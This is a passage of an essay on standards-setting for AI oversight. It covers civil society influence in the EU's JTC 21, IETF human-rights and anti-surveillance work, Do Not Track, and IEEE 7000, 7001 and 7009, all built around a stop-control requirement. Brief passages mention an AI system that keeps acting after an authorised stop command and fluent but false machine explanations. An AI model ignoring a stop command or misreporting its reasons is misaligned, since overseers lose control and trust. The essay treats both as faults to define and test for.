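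The study is small and names seven interviewees. Most of the experts Galvagna approached declined to take part, and the interviews date from before the AI Act became law. But its examples show how people with a seat and good evidence can still lose. During work on an international standard for the surface temperature of household appliances, ANEC presented evidence from experts in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives kept them. Giovannini believes they did so because thicker or different materials would have cost more, though only her account is on record.

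She also recalled a European standard for lifts, drafted mainly by representatives of five dominant manufacturers. They chose a colour contrast for the button panels that was too low for visually impaired people, and the consumer side could not get this changed in the committee. The Commission, which was outside the committee and had the power to reject its work, declined to cite the standard because it failed to meet accessibility requirements.

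### Grants and posts

According to the European Commission, the four Annex III organisations receive these average annual grants for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
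| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

SBS holds the most powerful of these posts, as convenor of a working group that handles some of the main standards for the AI Act. The convenor decides when the group has reached consensus. However, SBS represents small firms, which may want rules that are clear and cheap to follow but will also have to pay for any stop control the standard requires. The inclusiveness task group can publish newsletters and propose ways to widen participation, but it does not write requirements for AI systems.

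ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards of every kind, and between 14 and 17 experts on technical committees. In CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), it says it joins a project only if the standard directly affects workers, it has the expertise and it has the resources to stay for several years. It adds that commercial participants can recover their costs by selling products that meet the standard, whereas a union can't. ETUC already works on EN ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, so it would bring useful experience to a stop clause for AI.

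Every national body sees an Annex III organisation's formal opinion during the ballot, but the opinion does not count towards the result. ETUC calls the opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To change the vote, an organisation has to persuade the national bodies one by one, and ETUC does not have 34 experts to send to them.

Private money fills some of the gaps. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 9* (2025) reports that ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and prepare them to join their national mirror committees. This is a sensible use of a small budget because it puts people in the committees where votes are decided.

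There is less evidence that any of this has changed a text. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC's six years of work on another standard changed one line. One line can be enough if it specifies how quickly the system must stop. These results also look less dismal given that, according to David Filip, a Huawei employee who takes part in JTC 21, even industry experts are lucky if one to three of their own lines survive the editing.

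The clearest success in Galvagna's study comes from IEEE, where Ansgar Koene chaired a working group on algorithmic bias. He said participants without a computer science background had the idea for two annexes, one on cultural differences and one on how different legal systems treat bias, and that the standard would have had neither without them. Participants trained in social science also identified affected groups beyond those the law specifically protects.

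Less is documented about JTC 21 itself. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's task force on AI reviewed the drafts on risk management and quality management in June 2025 and submitted joint comments. The account ends with the working group still going through those comments. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but the drafts and discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a clause to the person who asked for it.

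### Why industry belongs in the room

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes highly technical people, and that private companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points have merit. A committee needs engineers who have built stop controls to tell it when a sudden halt would do harm. In November 2025 Commission officials attributed much of JTC 21's delay to a shortage of technical expertise, and excluding company engineers would make that shortage worse.

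More seats for civil society might not produce firmer requirements either. Koene, who also sits on JTC 21, told Galvagna that the committee's experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to set norms for society. Saint-Aubin, from the union side, didn't want standards to replace law and policy. Such a committee should find it easier to write a stop clause than a fairness clause. Filip thought a technical committee could work out how to reduce worker deaths from machinery, but not how much intrusion into workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

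However, expertise does not justify letting one company speak through several countries or letting consultants keep their clients secret. The burns case also suggests that the people who know most about a product may have the strongest reason to resist an expensive safety measure. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred standards based on best practice over enforceable requirements.

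Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the rule against conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. That is a good objection to banning interested parties, but it does not apply to disclosure. On publishing who sits in the groups, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. If every expert had to name an employer and any paying client at the start of a meeting, no engineer would have to leave, and the convenor would know whether seven experts raising their hands represented seven organisations or one.

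## Arguing for a value among engineers: human rights in internet standards

Advocates who win a seat in a standards body still have to persuade its engineers. The IETF, which writes internet protocols, shows how hard this can be, because anyone with an email address can object to a draft. Fees and membership rules did little to hold back a group of human rights advocates who arrived in 2014, but few engineers used the guidelines the group published three years later. However, in May 2014 the IETF had declared mass surveillance an attack on internet users, and its engineers spent the following years encrypting much of the traffic that had been sent in plain text.

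### A research group on human rights

In October 2014, two advocates told the IETF that they wanted to study how protocols affect human rights and to write guidelines for engineers. They set up the Human Rights Protocol Considerations group (HRPC) in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research arm. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) dates its formal start to July 2015. The first co-chairs were Niels ten Oever, then at the free-expression organisation Article 19, and Avri Doria, an internet governance activist. The anthropologist Corinne Cath, in *The Technology We Choose to Create*, counts about 75 active participants, roughly a third each from industry, NGOs and academia. The group's meetings drew up to 120 people, which suggests that engineers were at least curious.

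The group's main product, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017), appeared in October 2017 as RFC 8280. The RFC ("Request for Comments") series contains the IETF's standards, as well as non-binding research papers and essays. RFC 8280 is a research paper, a type of document that cannot become an Internet Standard. The paper describes how the group connected rights to engineering. Members interviewed more than 30 IETF leaders and authors, and used software to scan earlier RFCs for recurring technical concepts. They then matched each right with the concepts that support it. For example, they matched the right to security with reliability, confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and anonymity. Finally, they turned the concepts into questions for protocol designers.

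Ten Oever and Cath report that the group could not yet say whether hard-coding human rights into protocols was wise or even feasible. One camp in the literature, led by David Clark of MIT, opposes it. Clark and his co-authors argue that human rights are not absolute, that technology is only one of the tools people use to fight over them, and that it is dangerous to promise what a protocol can't deliver. They want designs that allow different outcomes in different places. Ian Brown and his co-authors reply that some universal values should be "baked into the architecture at design time", because engineers' choices shift power between groups of people whether or not the engineers intend it. The group asked only that designers make their choices consciously and write them down.

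In 2024 the group published a revised version as RFC 9620. Grover and ten Oever, in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, put questions to designers under 21 headings, including these:

| Heading | What designers should ask | Some of the rights at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Does the protocol let machines between sender and receiver perform functions of their own? | Expression, association |
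| Content signals | Could a network operator read parts of a message and treat some traffic worse? | Expression, non-discrimination |
| Anonymity and pseudonymity | Do identifiers persist, and can users reset them? | Non-discrimination, political participation |
| Censorship resistance | Are there choke points, and can users see when and why someone has restricted access? | Expression, association |
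| Remedy | Can the protocol help a harmed person seek redress without exposing everyone else? | Remedy, privacy |

Some of these questions have good engineering answers. Web servers can return error code 451 to show that a page is unavailable because of a legal demand, not a fault. An early idea for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, would have put a device's permanent hardware number in its address, letting eavesdroppers recognise the device wherever it went. Engineers have since developed addresses that change.

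The guidelines recommend no specific practices, though, because the IETF's protocols are too varied for that. Grover and ten Oever state that their document "is not an IETF product and is not a standard". Designers can still publish a protocol if they answer all of the guidelines' questions badly or never read them.

### What engineers think a protocol is for

Cath wanted to know why engineers made so little use of RFC 8280. She conducted 65 interviews and two years of ethnography, observing and taking part in the IETF's meetings and mailing lists. She first interviewed the most prolific contributors to HRPC's discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest five more people. (*Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021), the thesis that grew out of the same project, reports three years of fieldwork.)

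That method is good for learning how people argued, but it can't show how many IETF engineers held each view. Cath was also studying the reception of a document that had her name on it. She describes her role as penholder as a kind of rapporteur, who records the discussion without driving it, and says it gave her access she would otherwise have lacked. Still, someone in her position might find it easier to see faults in the engineers' culture than in the guidelines.

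Her main finding is a belief she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", which holds that engineers cannot and should not dictate how people use what they design. Interviewees liked to point out that the IETF has no protocol police. One explained on the mailing list that its standards are in effect advice. Network operators are free to ignore them, but following them lets operators exchange data with everyone else. To people who held this view, a demand that protocols protect human rights sounded like an attempt to make the advice binding.

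Both sides also wanted "connectivity" and quoted the same 1996 RFC to support it, but they meant different things by the word. The advocates meant that people should be able to reach each other, while many engineers meant that machines should be able to, and that the network should keep growing. This also suited the companies that employed the engineers, one of whom told Cath that "connectivity is about money".

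Others feared government involvement. One engineer said human rights made him think of the ITU, where states vote on standards, and he imitated a delegate addressing "Madame chairwoman" about the gentleman from "Slowbovia". Many engineers valued the IETF because it had kept states at a distance, and the advocates were invoking treaties that states had written, though they had not asked for state control.

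The advocates' evidence was another obstacle. Cath found that they struggled to argue for any social norm that engineers could not measure, test statistically and observe directly in the network. Participants dismissed her own research as "anecdotal" for much the same reason. Engineers will consider a claim that a protocol adds 40 milliseconds of delay because they can rerun the test, but they have no test for the claim that it discourages dissidents from meeting, which may be more important.

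When Cath wrote, only a few RFCs contained a section on human rights. One of them, a 2019 document about password security, gives the right to keep and bear arms as an example of a fundamental human right and presents the protocol as a weapon for self-defence. This broke no rule, because nobody had specified what such a section must establish. A provider that has to "document its considerations" about a stop button is equally free to decide what its document should establish.

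The IETF has a mixed record on politics. Cath summarized her findings in a talk for its research arm as "We Don't Do Politics," but in 1996 the IETF's leadership publicly opposed restrictions on encryption, and in 2000 it declined to build wiretapping into its protocols. Her thesis suggests that engineers take up public-interest causes mainly when someone threatens their own political commitments, such as liberty and autonomy. Those commitments came under threat in 2013.

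### Surveillance as a technical attack

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting internet communications on an enormous scale. By August the IETF had a mailing list for proposals in response. In November a crowded plenary discussed how to harden the internet, and early the next year 150 engineers attended a London workshop that had a waiting list. The IETF published RFC 7258 in May 2014.

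*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, often covert surveillance through intrusive gathering of the content of communications or data about them. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, whatever the motive. Spy agencies, advertisers and criminals can all use the same techniques, so a protocol that one of them can exploit is open to the others too.

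This definition let the IETF avoid an argument it would probably have lost. Engineers who thought the NSA was protecting their country could still agree that a secure protocol should resist what it was doing. Farrell and Tschofenig placed the legal and political side of surveillance outside the IETF's scope. Even so, the final round of comments ran to more than 1,000 emails, partly because some participants objected to writing such a message into the IETF's processes at all.

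Unlike the human rights guidelines, RFC 7258 records the consensus of the whole IETF and has the status of a Best Current Practice. It requires surprisingly little of designers. They must be able to explain how they have considered pervasive monitoring and, where it is relevant, justify their design, but they needn't add a section on it. On paper, this process requirement is looser than the guidelines' 21 headings of questions. The definition of the attack gave it force because reviewers could use it to recognize failure. A design fails if someone on the network can read what the sender meant to keep private, and anyone with the right software can check this by capturing the traffic.

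Much engineering work followed. A new version of TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, hid more of the opening exchange between browser and website. Engineers found ways to encrypt DNS queries, the lookups that reveal which sites a person visits. Let's Encrypt, a project outside the IETF, began issuing certificates in 2015 to help websites encrypt their traffic, and the IETF later standardised the tools that automate the process. Most email between servers travelled in plain text in 2013, but by 2023 mail services were encrypting more than 90% of it.

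Snowden's revelations were only part of the cause. Work on the new TLS began mainly because researchers had found weaknesses in the old one. Badii, who wrote the essay on human rights in the 2023 collection, credits the revelations with speeding up the removal of what she calls "technical" hesitations. She notes that encrypting DNS queries would have looked expensive or unnecessary before 2013. A statement from the IETF also didn't guarantee results. An attempt to encrypt another layer of network traffic failed because few people were interested and an alternative already existed.

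### Why surveillance got through

A "threat model" describes who might attack a system, what they can see or change, and what the design can do about it. Engineers already used threat models, and surveillance fitted into them easily, but human rights often did not. Badii gives several reasons why the IETF has not agreed to prioritise human rights: rights can conflict with each other, a protocol sometimes cannot prevent the violation, engineers may not know in advance what they ought to do, and the market or the law may block a protocol that already exists. Encrypted DNS is an example of conflicting rights. It hides people's browsing from censors, but opponents argue that it also hampers child protection and police investigations.

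The shock of the revelations helped too. Many engineers had believed that routine mass surveillance cost too much to be practical, and the documents proved them wrong. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote RFC 7258 and was then one of the IETF's security directors, recalls that the scale of the surveillance was alarming and "quite annoying". Human rights advocates had no comparable event to point to, and were asking engineers to think about harms that might follow from protocols not yet in use.

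Commercial interest is harder to isolate because companies rarely explain in public why they support a protocol. One of Cath's interviewees observed that Google benefited financially from QUIC, which moves web traffic faster and also encrypts it. The IETF's inaction on commercial monitoring is more telling evidence. RFC 7258 expressly includes "legal but privacy-unfriendly purposes by commercial enterprises" among the possible motives for monitoring, and Farrell considers many of the advertising industry's data-collection schemes egregious examples of such monitoring. Yet engineers have not treated these schemes as an attack, and he thinks they feel much less annoyance about the "hugely privacy-invasive activities" of companies that employ so many of them.

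The comparison is imperfect because, as Farrell acknowledges, companies often share personal data between their own servers, where no internet protocol can stop them. But the same engineers, working from the same definition, did far less when the observer was paying their salaries. A sound threat model was apparently not enough to overcome that conflict of interest.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

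In 2011 the web standards body W3C took up tracking by advertisers, setting up a working group to standardise Do Not Track. This browser setting added a short message, "DNT: 1", to every request for a web page. The message meant that the user did not want to be tracked, and each website decided how to respond.

The group therefore had to agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted the signal to limit the data that companies collected about people as they moved between sites. Advertising companies were more willing to stop showing targeted adverts than to stop collecting data, which they wanted for purposes such as market research. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express anyone's choice, which gave them a respectable reason to ignore the signal. The main coalition of US advertising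 trade groups walked out of the group in September 2013.

The working group eventually defined tracking, roughly as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. The definition was reasonable, but very few companies acted on it. In January 2019 the W3C closed the group, citing insufficient deployment, and published the specification as a note rather than a standard.

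In 2013, California tried to support Do Not Track with a law that required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, uses almost the same technology as Do Not Track. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" instead of "DNT: 1", but the new signal makes a narrower request, that sites not sell or share the user's data. Its designers took this from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents a right to opt out of such sales. Regulations under the Act require the businesses it covers to treat such a browser signal as a valid opt-out. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

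Colorado and several other states have since created similar duties for websites. A law California adopted in October 2025 will also require browser makers to offer their users an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The control is still much weaker than privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to be. Websites may still collect data for their own use, and they may ignore the signal where no law requires them to honor it.

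Something similar happened with the public records of who owns each internet domain name. According to Badii, the IETF tried several times to design a system that would protect owners' personal data while still allowing legitimate access. It eventually produced a workable protocol, but the organisation that oversees domain names did not have to consider imposing it until the EU's data protection regulation was in place. In such cases, according to CircleID's *Human Rights and Standards Development Organizations*, policy defines what should be done, technology what can be done and the market what actually gets done. The technology behind Global Privacy Control barely changed, but California made it expensive to ignore.

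### Should standards carry values at all?

Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei (spelled Badii in the 2023 essays) criticised HRPC's project in a 2018 article, *Requiem for a Dream*. As Cath summarises it, they consider such advocacy futile because it is technologically determinist. They say the advocates oversimplify how technology and society affect each other, and expect a protocol's design to determine what people do with it. Cath thinks they underrate the IETF's culture as a cause of the failure, and she isn't ready to give up on the work.

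Do Not Track supports Mueller and Badiei's argument, because a company can ignore a message that asks it to behave well. Encryption is a problem for their argument, because it prevents an eavesdropper from reading a message whatever the eavesdropper's government permits. But its effect has limits. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who worked on the Snowden documents, doubts that the NSA has become any less aggressive. Advocates can usefully ask whether a protocol can itself prevent the harm or only passes on a request. In a later essay, Badii similarly wants researchers to trace how particular protocols affect particular people, and advocates to use policy to get the helpful ones adopted.

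Staying out of the argument also has consequences. Marsan (2017) reported on a debate about HRPC's draft at an IETF plenary in Chicago, where the audience was split and some feared that ethical disputes would sidetrack the engineering. David Clark reminded them of the IETF's refusal in 2000 to write wiretapping standards. "It just meant they were made by someone else", he said. Clark told the engineers that they were designing the playing field, not the outcome of the game, but that clever designers could tilt the field. Tilting the field is a more modest ambition than writing rights into protocols, and easier to defend.

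The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, objects on different grounds. Its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* argue that governments should impose their values through laws, which elected politicians can debate, and leave technical standards to technical merit. Standards are voluntary, so a country that dislikes one can ignore it. On this view, opening the process to values also lets in those of authoritarian states. ITIF's main examples come from ITU, where Chinese companies proposed a facial recognition standard in 2019 that required databases to record people's race and skin colour.

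That example weakens ITIF's own distinction. A list of database fields is about as technical as requirements get, and ITIF rightly condemns this one because police could use it for ethnic profiling. The committee would have been taking a position on human rights even if nobody had mentioned them. ITIF also cites the IETF's decision on pervasive monitoring with approval, as proof that standards bodies can be ahead of the policy debate. It seems to accept values in standards when engineers express them in technical language.

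The claim that standards are voluntary is weaker for AI than for most internet protocols. In the EU, lawmakers have already debated human oversight and left much of the detail to a standards committee. If the committee declines to discuss values, arguing that they belong in law, the question returns to the legislature that just delegated it, and the provider decides in the meantime.

ITIF is more convincing when it warns that broad, rhetorical points about human rights will not influence a standards committee, and Cath's interviews support this. But technical skill was not enough either. HRPC's founders included an engineer with long experience of the IETF, and the group followed every procedural rule.

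### What carries over to AI committees

An advocate who tells JTC 21 that people must keep their autonomy will probably get the same polite attendance as HRPC. She could instead define a stop failure as any case in which a system keeps acting after an authorised person has used the stop control. As with pervasive monitoring, motive would not matter, so the definition would apply whether the cause was a software bug, a lost connection or a provider that preferred to finish the job. Engineers who disagree about human autonomy could still agree that this is a fault and work out how to test for it. The same approach is harder to apply to fairness, because the committee would first have to decide which unequal results count as faults.

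A stop command that one company's system sends to another's could easily be ignored, as Do Not Track was, because the IETF cannot make the receiving software agent obey it. The command needs a narrow meaning, and a law, contract or certificate has to oblige someone to obey it. It would be sensible to settle that duty before drafting the command, as the designers of Global Privacy Control did. A committee that drafts the command first may spend years arguing about what "stop" means while recipients are still free to ignore it.

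The IETF's timing is harder to copy. It went from the first Snowden story to an agreed text in eleven months, whereas an ISO/IEC project may take 36 months to reach the approval stage. A serious accident with an AI system might change minds in a committee, but that would not help if nobody had a clause to propose. The practical answer is to get a weak version of the clause into an open draft and keep a stronger one ready, along with its test.

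The engineers' favourite objection, that it isn't the committee's job to prescribe, should carry less weight in JTC 21 than it did at the IETF. The AI Act already requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, so JTC 21's members can plausibly argue only about how to make that possible. SC 42 has no single law behind it, so the objection is likely to remain strong there.

AI advocates are worse off in other ways. The IETF argued about RFC 7258 on public mailing lists, while JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so an advocate cannot easily call on outside experts when a clause is at risk. Outsiders also cannot test the stop button on a hospital's triage software without the hospital's permission, whereas anyone can capture internet traffic and check whether a service encrypts it.

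The commercial incentives are also less favourable. When the IETF moved against pervasive monitoring, much of the burden fell on spy agencies and on network operators who wanted to inspect traffic. A strict stop clause would burden AI providers, whose employees help draft the standard. Some providers may welcome it, since customers are more likely to trust a system they can switch off. But advocates should expect the sort of resistance that protected advertising, and look for allies among the hospitals, insurers and public agencies that will have to buy the systems and answer for what those systems do.

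## Deriving requirements from values: the IEEE 7000 series

Before advocates can recruit allies for a stop clause, someone has to turn "people should stay in control" into a requirement engineers can build from. The IETF's human rights guidelines left that work to each protocol designer. IEEE 7000 provides a method for deriving numbered system requirements from the values of the people the system will affect. Two related standards, IEEE 7001 on transparency and IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design, deal more directly with what a product has to do.

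### From an ethics initiative to published standards

In 2016 IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of standards projects, numbered from P7000 upwards, as a cornerstone of that initiative. The "P" marks a project, and IEEE drops it on publication. Eleven projects were under way by May 2018, according to *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018). The projects covered subjects including data privacy, algorithmic bias and "nudging", which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes as open or hidden attempts to influence a user's behaviour or emotions.

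These are the projects that bear most directly on a stop requirement:

| Project | Subject | IEEE authorised it | IEEE published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Process for addressing ethical concerns during design | 30 June 2016 | 15 September 2021 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 2016 | 2022 |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 June 2017 | 5 July 2024 |
| P7009.1 | Interventions when a system behaves anomalously | 12 November 2024 | Still forthcoming in June 2026 |

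IEEE (2021) lists IEEE 7000 as an active standard, and IEEE (2024) lists IEEE 7009 as active. The publication year for IEEE 7001 comes from *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). IEEE has also continued to open new projects, and in July 2026 its *PARs Under Development* included three on ethics oversight within organisations. P7999 covers the oversight itself, P7999.1 the qualifications of the people involved, and P7999.2 the certification of organisations.

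ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 through JTC 1's subcommittee for software and systems engineering rather than SC 42. They sell their edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), while IEEE provides its own for free. Free access makes it easier for outsiders to check a company's claim to follow the standard. But IEEE does not respond to requests for interpretation, so it won't tell them what an ambiguous clause means.

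### From a value to a system requirement

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, wrote the initial drafts of IEEE 7000 and was vice-chair of its working group. She and Till Winkler, another member of the group, have published two detailed explanations of the method. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) appeared while the standard was still a draft, and *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022) presents the final version.

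The standard gives a care robot for a nursing home as an example of a suitable product. Suppose a manufacturer wants to build one that lifts residents out of bed, and works through the five processes of IEEE 7000. (The robot and its requirements are only an illustration.)

The team first explores the context of use and writes a "concept of operations", which outlines the robot's parts, data flows and surroundings, and lists everyone the robot could affect. Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to visit the site where possible. By spending a night in the nursing home, the team might learn that one nurse covers two corridors, and that the resident in the robot's arms has the most reason to stop a lift. The team also has to examine the companies whose services the robot depends on. If the stop command travels through a cloud provider, the manufacturer needs to know what happens to the command when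 the connection fails. That may be hard to find out because, as Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge, customers have little influence over standard cloud services.

In the second process, the team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives look for the values at stake. They answer three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy:

- Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
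- How would it affect people's character in the long term? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the affected values do team members consider so important that society should preserve them? (duty ethics)

A fourth question can draw on the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system. A resident might answer the first question by saying she is afraid of hanging in the air with no way to stop the robot. In response to the second, a nurse might worry that staff will get used to not looking at residents during a lift.

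A "Value Lead", who needs to know both moral philosophy and system design, sorts the answers into core values and "value qualities", the specific ways in which a core value is fulfilled or undermined. This takes a lot of judgement. In a case study of a telemedicine start-up, stakeholders came up with 467 possible effects, good and bad, and grouping them into 14 core values took several days. Spiekermann and Winkler identified the core values by how often each came up, but they warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones. For example, a simple count would give little weight to being unable to stop the robot if only one resident mentioned it.

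Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values, using seven criteria from the standard. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and the organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end. But three of the criteria refer to the leaders' personal maxims, the organisation's stated principles and its business mission. Under another, the organisation need only consider existing ethical guidelines.

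In ranking values, Spiekermann and Winkler follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's preferences and form a natural hierarchy. A value that is good in itself ranks above one that is only good for something else. On that view, a resident's control over her own body outranks the efficiency of finishing every lift in 40 seconds. Few executives will know Scheler's work, however, and none of the seven criteria requires them to accept his hierarchy.

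The third process turns the ranked values into "ethical value requirements", which can apply to the organisation as well as the machine. The team first checks the stakeholders' answers against the law and the research literature for omissions. Each requirement should then contain qualifying words, such as "easy" or "instantly accessible", or a testable threshold. A tester has nothing to measure if the requirement is only that a resident can "easily" stop the robot.

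In the fourth process, risk-based design, engineers ask what could defeat each requirement and design a "control" against each threat. Where health or safety is at stake, they also assess how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and record the remaining risk.

The fifth process keeps the record, called the Value Register, open to later scrutiny. Numbers link each system requirement to the value behind it. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend also recording who took part, where they disagreed and who signed off. After launch, the team monitors whether the controls work and adds any harms that nobody foresaw. The register's entries for the stop requirement might look like this:

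| Entry | Content | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Core value 1 | Control over one's own body | The Value Lead proposes it and stakeholder representatives confirm it; executives rank it with them |
| Value quality 1.1 | Being able to interrupt a lift | Stakeholder representatives, with additions by the Value Lead |
| Ethical value requirement 1.1.1 | A resident can stop a lift without training or strength, and remains safely supported | The project team and the Value Lead |
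| Threats to 1.1.1 | Only the nurse's tablet has a stop control; the network fails during a lift | Engineers |
| System requirement | The robot shall have a stop button within the resident's reach that works without the network. When anyone presses it, the arms shall stop within one second and hold the resident's weight | Engineers |
| Organisational requirement | A nurse shall reach the resident within two minutes of any stop | Management |

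A different ranking could produce a different robot from the same answers. If the executives put efficiency first and the representatives go along, engineers might design the robot to complete each lift before responding to the button, and the register would still contain a complete chain from value to requirement.

An organisation can therefore fail IEEE 7000 by skipping a process, such as consulting the residents, but the only thresholds the robot must meet are those its makers set. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that following the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, and they leave the details of health, security and safety to other standards. An annex covers control over AI systems, but it is "informative", meaning it contains no requirements.

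### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The authors of IEEE 7001 chose the value themselves, transparency, and divided it into levels that an assessor can check on a finished product. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft that became the standard. It covers five groups of people: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The assessor only has to establish whether the feature that a level calls for is present. For robots, two of the scales are roughly as follows:

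| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation does so | A time-stamped log records sensor inputs, user commands and the signals that move the robot |
| 3 | The robot can explain what it just did | The log also follows an existing standard and records high-level decisions |
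| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if …?" | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

Several of these levels would help people find out whether the care robot stops, though none requires it to. With a level 2 log, an investigator could compare the time of the stop command with the time the robot's motors last received a signal to move. At level 4 for users, a resident could ask in advance what the robot would do if she pressed the button.

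A product can clearly fail one of these levels, but it needs only level 1 for a single group to comply, so a robot with a decent manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want manufacturers to report the levels for all five groups.

The manufacturer also decides which levels a product needs, preferably after an ethical risk assessment. In a worked example, the fictional maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner explains that it did not aim for a higher level for users because the machine has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. Written reasons like these are useful because a hospital can dispute them before it buys.

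The working group deliberately set most of the higher levels beyond what products could do at the time. Language models have since made it easy to produce a fluent explanation, so the difficulty now is knowing whether it is true. The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, but checking that the robot has an explanation function would not detect a plausible but false answer.

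### Fail-safe design in IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009 is the closest of the three standards to the stop requirement. In the original project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), IEEE promised a way to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. It also identified a need for technical criteria for safely ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations". A buyer could have used that scale to compare two care robots.

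The group expected to submit the standard for approval in October 2019, but did not begin its ballot until November 2023. In the published scope, IEEE (2024) promises methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms, but no longer mentions measuring, testing, certifying or a scale.

The clauses may still contain the tests despite the narrower scope. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" for design, which suggests that a design can fail it. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace also introduces the group's evidence base of 505 publications, nearly three-quarters of them research syntheses, but cautions that a listed publication did not necessarily influence the standard. Anyone citing IEEE 7009 in a contract for the care robot should first check that the standard contains a test the robot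 could fail, and add one to the contract if it doesn't.

The same group is now working on P7009.1, which covers what to do when an autonomous system behaves anomalously, roughly the situation in which someone would press a stop button. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes capabilities that provide a basis for such interventions when they form part of an operator's safety management system. The result could be a firm requirement for the robot or only a procedure for the nursing home. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the standard as forthcoming. According to Wallace, any interested party can join the group, so it is a good place to propose a stop clause.

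### Evidence from use

There is little evidence on how well IEEE 7000 works, and most of it comes from people who helped write the standard. In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler said they had tested the method in four case studies. In one, a telemedicine company's business plan had anticipated 12 values, far fewer than the stakeholders' answers revealed. Their 2022 article reports that stakeholders in three case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. They also say the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development.

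These figures measure how many ideas people had at the design stage. They don't show that the additional harms were serious or that the finished products hurt fewer people. People who are asked three broad questions about values will almost certainly produce a longer list than people who aren't.

The case studies are more informative about obstacles. The telemedicine study showed that managers were less willing to change a product's mission once they had settled its business purpose. Spiekermann also interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, who thought the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system. He said he would "definitely use it again", but he is only one user and was speaking to the method's inventor.

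Evidence for IEEE 7001 is scarce too. Winfield and colleagues' two worked examples, the vacuum cleaner and a robot teddy bear, are fictional. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment that used the standard to design how a robot informed the people it interacted with. The modest but useful result shows that engineers can build something from the standard.

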